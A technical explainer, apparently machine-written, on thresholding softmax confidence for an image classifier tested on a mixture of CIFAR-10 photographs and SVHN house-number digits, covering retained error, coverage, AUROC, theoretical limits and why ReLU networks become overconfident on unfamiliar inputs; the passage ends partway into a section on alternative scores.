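# Confidence thresholds and out-of-distribution inputs: the error rate of retained predictions when CIFAR-10 is mixed with SVHN

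## The classifier, the two image sets and the option to abstain

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one category from a list that does not change after training. It does this even for pictures that belong to none of the categories. If the list has ten kinds of object, such as cat, ship and truck, and the picture shows a house number, every possible output is wrong. The best outcome is then no answer, which engineers usually arrange by attaching a number, called its confidence, to each prediction and discarding the predictions whose confidence is too low.

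In a common test of this arrangement, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then run it on a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training and house-number digits from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). They raise the required confidence in small steps and plot the fraction of retained predictions that are wrong at each step. A curve that falls quickly suggests that the classifier is less confident on the digits and on the photographs it misclassifies. But the height and shape of the curve also depend on choices unrelated to the classifier, such as how many digits are in the mixture.

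### Two sets of small pictures

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10 as a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

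Netzer, Wang and colleagues at Google and Stanford introduced SVHN in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) as a benchmark for reading digits in photographs, which is much harder than reading scanned handwriting. A detection program found house-number signs in Street View pictures of urban areas in various countries, and paid workers marked and transcribed the digits. For the version relevant here, Netzer and colleagues widened the box around each digit into a square and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels. It has 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits, from 0 to 9, plus about half a million easier ones for extra training. Netzer and colleagues estimated that people read the test digits correctly 98% of the time. The images are therefore legible, but a classifier limited to CIFAR-10's ten object classes has no correct label for them.

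CIFAR-10 and SVHN are convenient to pair because their images have the same format. Both use a 32-by-32 grid with three colour values per pixel, so a network built for CIFAR-10 can take SVHN digits unchanged. Images in other formats need preparation, and the experimenter has to choose the method. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) made one set of TinyImageNet images by cropping and another by shrinking, and reported the results separately.

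CIFAR-10 and SVHN also have no classes in common, so any CIFAR-10 label given to an SVHN image is wrong. By contrast, CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes, includes pickup trucks, and it is debatable whether a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong to label one "truck". In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained on CIFAR-100 and had to remove 2,502 overlapping images from the two out-of-distribution collections most similar to it.

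An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, which here means a CIFAR-10 test image. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. An SVHN digit is also a novel-class input, meaning that its true class is missing from the classifier's list, so no prediction is right. A badly blurred photograph of a frog is OOD but not a novel-class input, because "frog" is still the correct answer.

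### From scores to a decision

The last layer of a classification network produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. A function named softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. For class k with logit z_k, the result is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)],

where K is the number of classes. Take three classes, cat, dog and ship, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat", and its confidence is 0.67, the largest of the three. If the logits were 4, 2 and 0, the prediction would still be "cat" but the confidence would rise to 0.87.

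The probabilities add up to one for any picture, including a house number, and the list has no entry for "none of these". With ten classes, the confidence therefore can never fall below 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three logits in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image that scores poorly for every class can still receive a high confidence.

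This quantity has several names, including maximum softmax probability, maximum class probability and softmax response. It is the usual score, but others can replace it.

The decision rule retains a prediction if its confidence is at or above a threshold, τ, and discards it otherwise. Coverage is the fraction of test inputs whose predictions are retained. Retained error, which much of the literature calls selective risk, is the fraction of retained predictions that count as wrong. If 60 of 100 predictions are retained and 6 of those 60 are wrong, coverage is 60% and retained error is 10%, regardless of how many of the 40 discarded predictions were right. When the test set includes SVHN digits, a retained prediction on a digit usually counts as an error.

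### Three tasks that share one score

Researchers use the same confidence score for three tasks. Error detection, also called failure prediction, means telling the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones when every test image is familiar. OOD detection means telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, whatever the classifier answered. Selective classification means deciding which answers to keep. The table shows what the score must do in each task.

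| Test image | Error detection | OOD detection | Selective classification on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image, correct label | high score | high score | keep |
| CIFAR-10 image, wrong label | low score | high score | discard |
| SVHN digit | not in the test | low score | discard |

Error detection and OOD detection require different scores for a misclassified CIFAR-10 image. If the network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" with confidence 0.45, the low score helps error detection by flagging the mistake, but it hurts OOD detection because the photograph is in-distribution. The error curve for the mixed test set measures selective classification, in which the classifier should abstain on both misclassified CIFAR-10 images and SVHN digits.

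A standard measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test image has a higher score than a randomly chosen SVHN digit, with ties counting half. For example, if three CIFAR-10 images have confidences 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two digits have 0.70 and 0.40, the CIFAR-10 image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.60 and 0.70), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score with no information gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

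Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a large network trained on CIFAR-10, with the full SVHN test set as the unfamiliar images. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.939, which means it ranks roughly one in sixteen random pairs of a CIFAR-10 and an SVHN image in the wrong order. A deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starts, reached 0.960. Mahalanobis distance had the best single-network score, 0.984. It measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the training images, and does not use the softmax output.

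A high AUROC does not guarantee that a given threshold will work, because AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence. If every CIFAR-10 image had confidence 0.999 and every digit 0.998, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.9 would let every digit through. Berger and colleagues saw something similar with chest X-rays. When they used ODIN, a method that slightly alters each image before classification, all the confidences were very high unless they also rescaled the logits, yet AUROC was the same either way. AUROC also does not reflect whether the labels on the CIFAR-10 images are correct or how many digits the test set contains.

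Digits and animals look very different, so a classifier's success in separating them is weak evidence that it can handle subtler cases. When the same group gave X-rays of fractures to a classifier trained only on two chest conditions, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability was only 0.678. With a second pair of conditions, and with fractures and pneumonia as the unfamiliar material, it was 0.458, slightly worse than chance.

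There is good evidence that a score's success at detecting OOD inputs does not carry over to detecting a classifier's own mistakes. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested error detection on CIFAR-10 alone, using AUROC to measure how well each score separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Maximum softmax probability reached 0.923, while a distance from class averages, simpler than the one in Berger's study, reached only 0.822. Those results come from one network and one training run, but *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) also reports that distance-type methods designed for OOD detection consistently do worse than maximum softmax probability at this task.

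Training choices can also improve one job while making the other worse, so a network needs to be tested on both. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-100 network with one trained on images that had patches of other images pasted in. The patched training improved the separation of CIFAR-100 from handwritten digits, as measured by an OOD score they chose, but made softmax confidence a worse guide to which CIFAR-100 answers were right.

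### Where the method comes from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to predict, which engineers called the reject option, is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 are among the earliest on it. Chow assumed that the true probability of each class is known for every input. In that case, the best policy is to reject an input whenever its largest class probability falls below a threshold, and how bad an error is relative to a rejection determines that threshold. Thresholding a network's confidence applies the same rule with softmax outputs in place of the true probabilities, a large substitution that is the source of most of the trouble with unfamiliar images.

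El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined the terms now used in the field. A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a selection function that accepts or rejects each input. Coverage is the average of the selection function, risk is the average loss over accepted inputs, and the relation between the two is the risk-coverage trade-off. Their theory concentrates on an idealised case in which at least one candidate classifier is always right. In that case, a learner that must never err should reject every input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. They point out that thresholding a score, which they call a commonly used heuristic, does not produce this optimal selection function.

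The heuristic still works well on familiar images. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5% and used roughly 5,000 labelled images to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate of retained predictions under 1% with probability 99.9%. The rule retained 78.6% of predictions on another 5,000 or so images, and 0.92% of the retained predictions were wrong. With a looser target of 5%, it retained 96% of predictions, with an error rate of 4.9%. The guarantee assumes that later images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Adding SVHN digits breaks that assumption, so the method no longer guarantees any limit on the error rate.

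Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made softmax confidence the standard starting point for detecting unfamiliar images in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They asked whether the maximum softmax probability could detect both errors and out-of-distribution inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of 5%, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93. They used photographs of scenes, rather than SVHN, as the unfamiliar images, and the probability separated these from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95.

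The confidences were far too high. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80%, and the scene photographs averaged 72%. Pure random noise averaged 91% in a network trained on handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading when read in isolation as confidence, but still useful for ranking. This distinction matters when choosing a threshold. If wrong answers average 80% confidence, a threshold of 0.5 would retain at least 60% of them.

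Maximum softmax probability and the pairing of CIFAR-10 with SVHN are both still in use. Shin and Kim call maximum softmax probability the canonical baseline for failure prediction. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trains its networks on CIFAR-10 and uses SVHN to test OOD detection, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes SVHN among the six unfamiliar sets in its CIFAR-10 benchmark. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses the pair to test methods that score images without a classifier. One older method of this kind flags the images that are least likely under a model of the training data. That method and two other older ones gave most of their highest "unfamiliar" scores to CIFAR-10 photographs rather than to SVHN digits.

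## How the error curve is computed and read

Drawing the curve takes one trained classifier and the two test sets. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Run the classifier on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 26,032 SVHN test images.
2. For each image, record the class with the largest probability (the prediction) and that probability (the confidence).
3. Mark each CIFAR-10 prediction right or wrong by comparing it with the image's label. Mark every SVHN prediction wrong.
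4. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and discard every prediction whose confidence is below τ.
5. Divide the number of wrong predictions that remain by the number of all predictions that remain. This is the retained error at τ.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for many values of τ, and plot the retained error against τ.

The classifier runs once per image, and changing τ only changes which of the stored predictions are counted. The calculation does not use SVHN's digit labels. Marking every SVHN prediction wrong is a convention that some researchers don't follow. For example, *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) leaves accuracy on SVHN undefined.

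In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) warn of two shortcuts that make unfamiliar images artificially easy to detect. One is to rescale the pixels of the unfamiliar set differently from those of the familiar set. The other is to let batch normalisation, a network component that rescales internal values by their average and spread, calculate those figures from a test batch that contains only digits. A single odd image can then reveal that the whole batch is unfamiliar. A classifier in use would rarely receive such a batch, so van Amersfoort and colleagues use the figures stored during training.

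### The formula and its terms

Four quantities determine the retained error:

R(τ) = [π·a_out + (1 − π)·a_in·e_in] / [π·a_out + (1 − π)·a_in]

- π is the OOD share, the fraction of the mixed test set that comes from SVHN. With both full test sets it is 26,032/36,032, or 0.722.
- a_out is the fraction of SVHN images whose predictions are retained at threshold τ.
- a_in is the fraction of CIFAR-10 images whose predictions are retained at τ.
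- e_in is the fraction of retained CIFAR-10 predictions that are wrong.

The denominator is the coverage of the whole mixture, and the numerator is the part of the mixture that is both retained and wrong. The numerator includes every retained SVHN prediction, since all of them count as errors, but only the fraction e_in of retained CIFAR-10 predictions. The experimenter sets π, while the other three quantities depend on the classifier and change with τ.

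A second way of writing the formula makes the curve easier to interpret. Let s be the fraction of retained predictions that fall on SVHN images. Then

R(τ) = s + (1 − s)·e_in.

The retained error can therefore never be lower than s. A good CIFAR-10 classifier has a small e_in at high thresholds, so R(τ) is then close to s, and the curve mostly tracks how many digits remain among the retained predictions. The ratio of digits to photographs among them is

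s/(1 − s) = [π/(1 − π)] × [a_out/a_in].

With both full test sets, the first factor is 2.6. Raising the threshold lowers s only if it removes a larger proportion of the SVHN digits than of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

### An example with both full test sets

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The counts below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a real network.

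| Threshold | CIFAR-10 retained | Of these, wrong | SVHN retained | Coverage | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 26,032 | 100% | 73.6% |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 100 | 2,603 | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| 0.99 | 7,500 | 15 | 260 | 21.5% | 3.5% |

At a threshold of 0 the classifier retains every prediction, so the errors are the 500 misclassified photographs plus all 26,032 digits, out of 36,032 images. At 0.9 it retains 11,603 predictions, of which 2,703 are wrong (100 photographs and 2,603 digits), an error rate of 23.3%. The formula gives the same result. With a_out at 0.10, a_in at 0.90 and e_in at 100/9,000, or 0.011, the numerator is 0.0750 and the denominator is 0.3220, so the ratio is 0.233. An a_out of 10% is plausible, since *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* reports a CIFAR-10 model that accepted 9.75% of SVHN images under its own acceptance rule.

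In the middle row, almost a quarter of the retained predictions are wrong, even though the classifier has discarded 90% of the digits and only 10% of the photographs. It is wrong on barely 1% of the photographs it keeps, but the test set has 2.6 digits for every photograph, so even a tenth of the digits is a large number. Digits account for at least 94% of the errors in every row.

The height of the curve at τ = 0 depends only on the sizes of the two test sets and the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it provides almost no information about confidence. A much better classifier, with 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, would start at an error rate of 72.5% instead of 73.6%.

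The curve also doesn't show how many correct answers are lost at a high threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.99 lowers the retained error from 73.6% to 3.5%, but it also reduces the number of correct answers from 9,500 to 7,485, a loss of about a fifth. Reporting coverage, or a_in, next to the curve helps show this loss.

### The flat start

The left end of the curve is always flat. Because the largest of ten softmax probabilities is always at least 0.1, thresholds of 0.1 or less discard nothing. In the example, the retained error stays at 73.6% from τ = 0 to τ = 0.1. If the lowest confidence on any test image is 0.25, the flat part extends to 0.25.

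The floor on confidence comes from the softmax function, and other scores need not have one. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit of that class. These probabilities do not have to add up to one, so all of them can be low at once. If all ten logits for an image are −3, softmax gives each class 0.10, while the separate probabilities are only 0.047 each. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore discard the image under the one-vs-all score but keep it under softmax. The same threshold does not mean the same thing for classifiers that use different scores.

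Padhy and colleagues used a confidence plot to compare separate probabilities with softmax on networks trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN or CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. The separate probabilities gave more robust accuracy over a wider range of thresholds, while softmax produced more errors at high confidence. One variant, which also based its logits on distance from learned class centres, still did poorly on AUROC because its scores for unfamiliar images overlapped heavily with its scores for misclassified familiar ones. This overlap hurts OOD detection but has little effect on the confidence plot, which counts both kinds of image as errors that the threshold should remove.

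### The original plot and the reversed pair

The plot comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The three DeepMind researchers wanted to test whether a network's uncertainty estimates are useful for making decisions. They had in mind a system that uses the network's prediction when its confidence is high and otherwise falls back on something else, such as a person or a simpler model.

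They trained small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of MNIST digits and same-sized images of letters from NotMNIST. For each threshold from 0 to 1, they plotted the accuracy of the predictions with confidence at or above it. Accuracy is one minus the retained error, so their plot is the error-confidence curve turned upside down, and a good classifier's line rises with the threshold.

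Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. MC-dropout keeps doing this at test time and averages the probabilities over several runs, which makes one network behave somewhat like an ensemble. In a comparison with deep ensembles, MC-dropout had low accuracy on the mixture even at high thresholds, because it gave some letters very confident digit labels. The deep ensembles were much more robust, but their networks still agreed most strongly on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1. An unfamiliar image that resembles a known class can therefore pass a high threshold even when the method works well overall.

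*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) plots error instead of accuracy and states that every NotMNIST prediction counts as incorrect. It uses the same setup for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, reversed the roles of the two image sets, training on SVHN and treating CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. Their model computes the usual class probabilities and a density, which measures how likely the image is under the training data. If the density falls below a cut-off based on the lowest value among the training images, the model replaces its class probabilities with ones that ignore the image, such as 0.1 for every digit. In that case the image has a confidence of 0.1, and any higher threshold excludes it.

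This worked well for the reversed pair. The densities of SVHN and CIFAR-10 images were clearly separated, and the confidence plot showed that the model could reject the CIFAR-10 images. However, adding a density component raised the classifier's error rate on SVHN from 4.26% to between 4.86% and 7.27%, depending on how much weight the density had in training.

Nalisnick and colleagues warn that density models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones, so the rule is not guaranteed to work. It also matters which dataset is the familiar one. The likelihood-based method tested in *The Signal in the Noise* failed when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set.

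Reversing the pair also changes where the curve starts. With both full test sets, only 10,000 of the 36,032 images would be unfamiliar. The curve for a classifier with 4.26% error on SVHN would start at a retained error of about 31%, less than half the starting value in the worked example. This lower starting value does not indicate a better classifier.

### Why the curve should fall

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reason that predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 should be more accurate than those with a confidence of at least 0.8, so the error curve should fall steadily as the threshold τ rises.

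Increasing τ can lower or raise the retained error, depending on which predictions it removes. For example, raising τ from 0.8 to 0.9 discards the predictions with confidences between those values. The retained error falls if the discarded predictions have an error rate higher than the retained error at 0.8, and rises if their error rate is lower.

In the worked example, raising the confidence threshold from 0 to 0.9 discards 24,429 predictions, 97.5% of which are wrong. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 discards another 3,843, of which 63% are wrong (2,343 digits and 85 misclassified photographs). The curve falls both times because these error rates are well above the retained error before each increase, which was 73.6% and then 23.3%.

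The error curve can fall even when the confidences are inaccurate as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are right. A calibrated classifier would be wrong on at most 10% of predictions with confidence between 0.9 and 0.99. The classifier in the example is wrong on 63% of them, but its curve still falls because its less confident predictions are, on the whole, wrong more often.

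The plot also gives a quick check for overconfidence. If a classifier were calibrated on the mixture, every prediction retained at τ would have at least a τ chance of being right, so the retained error could not exceed 1 − τ. On the plot, this limit is a straight line from 100% at τ = 0 to zero at τ = 1. The example exceeds it at both high thresholds, with an error of 23.3% at τ = 0.9, where the limit is 10%, and 3.5% at τ = 0.99, where the limit is 1%. If a curve is above the line by more than chance could explain, the classifier is overconfident on this mixture. Staying below the line does not prove calibration, because a classifier can also be underconfident.

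### Plateaus and rises at high thresholds

A plateau means that each slice has about the same error rate as the predictions that remain. Within that range, confidence no longer helps to tell wrong answers from right ones. Suppose that raising τ from 0.99 to 0.999 in the example halved the numbers of photographs, misclassified photographs and digits. The retained error would stay at 3.5%, but half of the correct answers would be discarded. A plateau close to zero leaves few errors to remove, but at 20%, one in five of the retained predictions is wrong and raising the threshold within that range will not help. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took low accuracy at high thresholds, which MC-dropout showed on the letters, as evidence of overconfident wrong predictions.

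A rise in the curve means the classifier is more confident in some of its errors than in many of its correct answers. Suppose a still higher threshold left 200 digits and 3,000 photographs, 5 of them misclassified. The retained error would rise from 3.5% to 6.4%, because the higher threshold would remove 60% of the photographs but only 23% of the digits.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed when raising the threshold helps or hurts accuracy. They give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Their confidence scale starts at zero, so a threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero and keeps the confident ones, both right (large positive margins) and wrong (large negative margins). For symmetric margin distributions that meet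 a further condition on their shape, as the ordinary bell curve does, they proved that accuracy rises with the threshold if at least half of all predictions are right before any are discarded, and falls otherwise.

Before thresholding, only 26.4% of predictions on the mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are correct. If the margins followed a bell curve, thresholding would increase the retained error: discarding every prediction within one standard deviation of zero would raise it from 73.6% to about 87%. In the worked example the error falls because the margins are far from symmetric. Most of the wrong predictions, on digits, have low confidence, while most of the correct ones, on photographs, have high confidence. Since the error can rise on a test set with this many unanswerable images, a falling curve shows that the classifier tends to be less confident on the digits.

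Jones and colleagues also saw error rise in practice. They tested classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five, but it did not always improve accuracy on the group of inputs that the classifier handled worst. On CelebA, a set of photographs classified by hair colour, more confident predictions about the worst group were more likely to be wrong. On a set of bird photographs and a set of chest X-rays, accuracy on the worst group rose and then fell, so real classifiers can produce an error curve that dips in the middle. The theorem does not cover those two cases, because more than half of the predictions were right at the lowest threshold but the margins had a longer tail on the wrong side.

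Jones and colleagues note that estimates become noisy when few predictions remain, so not every bump at the right-hand end of the curve needs an explanation. At an error rate of 3.5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points with 7,760 retained predictions and about 2.6 points with 50. When only 50 remain, one more mistake raises the error rate by 2 points.

At τ = 1 there may be no retained predictions, which leaves the error rate undefined (0/0). Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define accuracy as 0 when nothing is retained. An error plot that followed this convention would jump to 100% at the last point, regardless of how well the classifier performs. It is safer to end the curve at the highest threshold that retains any predictions.

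### The best possible curve

Even a perfect classifier cannot reach zero error at every coverage, because most of the mixture is SVHN images, which have no correct CIFAR-10 label. van Amersfoort and colleagues plot accuracy against the fraction of images rejected, which is one minus coverage. Their "Theoretical Maximum" curve shows the accuracy of a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image correctly and rejects every SVHN image before any CIFAR-10 image.

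The limit follows from counting. Let c be the coverage. The CIFAR-10 images make up a fraction 1 − π of the mixture, and they are the only images that can have a correct prediction. As long as c is no larger than 1 − π, the system can retain only correctly labelled photographs, and its error is zero. Beyond that point it has run out of photographs, and every further prediction it retains is on a digit. The lowest possible retained error is therefore

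- 0 if c ≤ 1 − π,
- 1 − (1 − π)/c if c > 1 − π.

With both full test sets, 1 − π is 10,000/36,032, or 27.8%. A perfect system makes no errors up to a coverage of 27.8% and must make errors above it. Its error is 44.5% at a coverage of 50% and 72.2% at full coverage. Van Amersfoort and colleagues likewise give about 28% as the best possible accuracy when the system rejects nothing. For their other pair, FashionMNIST clothing images mixed with MNIST digits, this figure is 50% because the two test sets are the same size.

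A real classifier also mislabels some photographs, and no threshold can correct a wrong label. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, account for this by using as a limit the error that the same predictions would give if the confidence score ranked every correct one above every wrong one. This limit is zero until coverage exceeds the classifier's accuracy at full coverage. In their example, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested only on familiar images had an error rate of 29%, so the ideal ranking would have no errors up to 71% coverage. The real softmax ranking had about 6% error at 50% coverage.

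Rabanser and Papernot express the same limit in terms of accuracy. If a fraction A of all predictions is correct, the highest possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most A, and A/c when c is larger. In the worked example, A is 9,500/36,032, or 26.4%, slightly less than the 27.8% a perfect classifier would have. The table compares the example with both limits.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error in the example | Lowest error with the same predictions | Lowest error with a perfect classifier |
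|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| 0.9 | 32.2% | 23.3% | 18.1% | 13.8% |
| 0.99 | 21.5% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the 23.3% error at a threshold of 0.9 is unavoidable. The classifier retains 11,603 predictions at that threshold but has only 9,500 correct answers in total, so the error at that coverage must be at least 18.1%. Better ranking could in principle remove the remaining 5.2 percentage points, which Rabanser and Papernot call the selective classification gap. At 0.99 the whole 3.5% error is avoidable, because the classifier retains fewer predictions than it has correct answers.

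The limit for a given set of predictions is slightly better than any score can achieve in practice. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that some CIFAR-10 cats and dogs are impossible to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier will get some of these right by luck, and no score computed from the pixels can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues plotted the results on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN mixture for an ensemble of five networks and for their own method, which runs a single network and measures how close an image is to the nearest class centre. The two performed very similarly. On the clothing and digits, the single network did better, even though the ensemble had the advantage of being 1.2 percentage points more accurate on the clothing images.

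These limits apply to curves drawn against coverage. The ideal curve has no fixed shape when drawn against the threshold. One system might label every photograph correctly with confidence 1 and give every digit a confidence of 0.1. Its error would be 72.2% up to τ = 0.1 and zero above that. A second system might label the photographs just as well but with confidence 0.6, and give the digits 0.5. Its error would stay at 72.2% until τ = 0.5, although it separates the two sets equally well.

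## The confidence score and why it can be high on unfamiliar images

A CIFAR-10 classifier learns from photographs labeled with their correct classes. For each photograph, the training program computes a penalty, usually the cross-entropy loss −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The penalty is 0.11 if p_y is 0.9 and 2.30 if p_y is 0.1. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty.

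Every training photograph shows one of the ten classes, so the penalty never depends on what the network outputs for a house number. Two networks can fit the photographs equally well but give very different probabilities for the same digit, and training does not favour the less confident one. The features a network learns only have to distinguish the ten classes. If round shapes near the bottom of a picture distinguish trucks from frogs and birds, the network can use them, and the lower loop of a "6" may then raise the probability of "truck".

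Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate two quantities. One is p(in | x), the probability that image x comes from the training distribution at all. The other is p(k | x, in), the probability of class k if it does. An ordinary classifier estimates only the second. On a mixture with SVHN, the chance that answer k is right is the product

p(in | x) × p(k | x, in).

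Suppose a digit looks far more like a truck than any other CIFAR-10 class, so that p(truck | x, in) is 0.95, but the chance that it is a CIFAR-10 photograph is only 0.02. The chance that "truck" is right is then 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, but an ordinary classifier gives a confidence of 0.95. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a classifier with an eleventh "background" class would ideally output the product, but it needs unfamiliar images to train on.

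### Confidence far from the training data

Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such networks assign a confidence close to 1 to some class if the input is moved far enough from the training data.

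A linear classifier with two classes shows why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂. The training examples of class A lie around (1, 0) and those of class B around (−1, 0). After training, the logit of A exceeds the logit of B by d = 2x₁. The softmax confidence is then 1/(1 + exp(−|d|)).

At (1, 0), in the middle of class A, the confidence is 0.88. At (3, 0), beyond the training examples, it is 0.998, and at (10, 0) it is within a few billionths of 1. The confidence rises with distance from the boundary between A and B, even when the point is also getting farther from all the training data. The second feature has no effect, so the point (3, 50), which resembles nothing in the training set, also gets 0.998.

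The proof for a deep ReLU network has four steps.

1. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one for good.
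3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of the others by a gap that grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no region has two classes with the same v_k. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Dividing all logits by a fixed number does not prevent high confidence far from the training data, because the gap between the logits still grows without limit. Some other architectures avoid this problem, such as radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, the network gives all classes almost equal probability.

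The theorem does not show that SVHN digits get high confidence, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values in both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images lie between 0 and 1, and an SVHN digit is not a CIFAR-10 photograph multiplied by a large number. Hein and colleagues write that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images.

They also tested how much the limit on pixel values matters. They multiplied random-noise images by increasing factors until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 and produced invalid pixel values. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. A network can therefore be very confident on valid images with no recognisable content, but these images are extreme noise patterns, and the network could respond differently to house numbers.

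The same CIFAR-10 network, which had a test error of 8.87%, had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN digits. The SVHN mean was much higher than the 0.10 that would suit an image that belongs to none of the ten classes. AUROC was 0.850. The threshold that retained 95% of CIFAR-10 images also retained 78.3% of the digits.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, blame the overconfidence on treating the learned weights as exact. They replace each weight with a bell-shaped distribution and average the prediction over it. In the linear example, let the weights on x₁ and x₂ have means 2 and 0 and variance 1 each. The averaged confidence is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), where

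z = 2x₁ / √(1 + (π/8)(x₁² + x₂²)).

The numerator and the denominator now grow at the same rate, so the confidence levels off. It is 0.84 at (1, 0) and 0.94 at (3, 0), and it never exceeds 0.96 however far the point moves. At (3, 50) it is 0.55 instead of 0.998, because the classifier no longer treats x₂ as irrelevant.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, in the two-class case, confidence on inputs far from the training data stays below a limit that is less than 1, even if only the last layer has uncertain weights. Their experiments suggest that the benefit extends to more classes. The limit can still be high, for example 0.96. Widening the weight distributions lowers it, but also lowers confidence on familiar images.

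### The main scores and what they cost

Maximum class probability is the cheapest score, since the network has already computed the ten probabilities. It ignores how the rest of the probability is divided. Predictive entropy takes this into account:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K).

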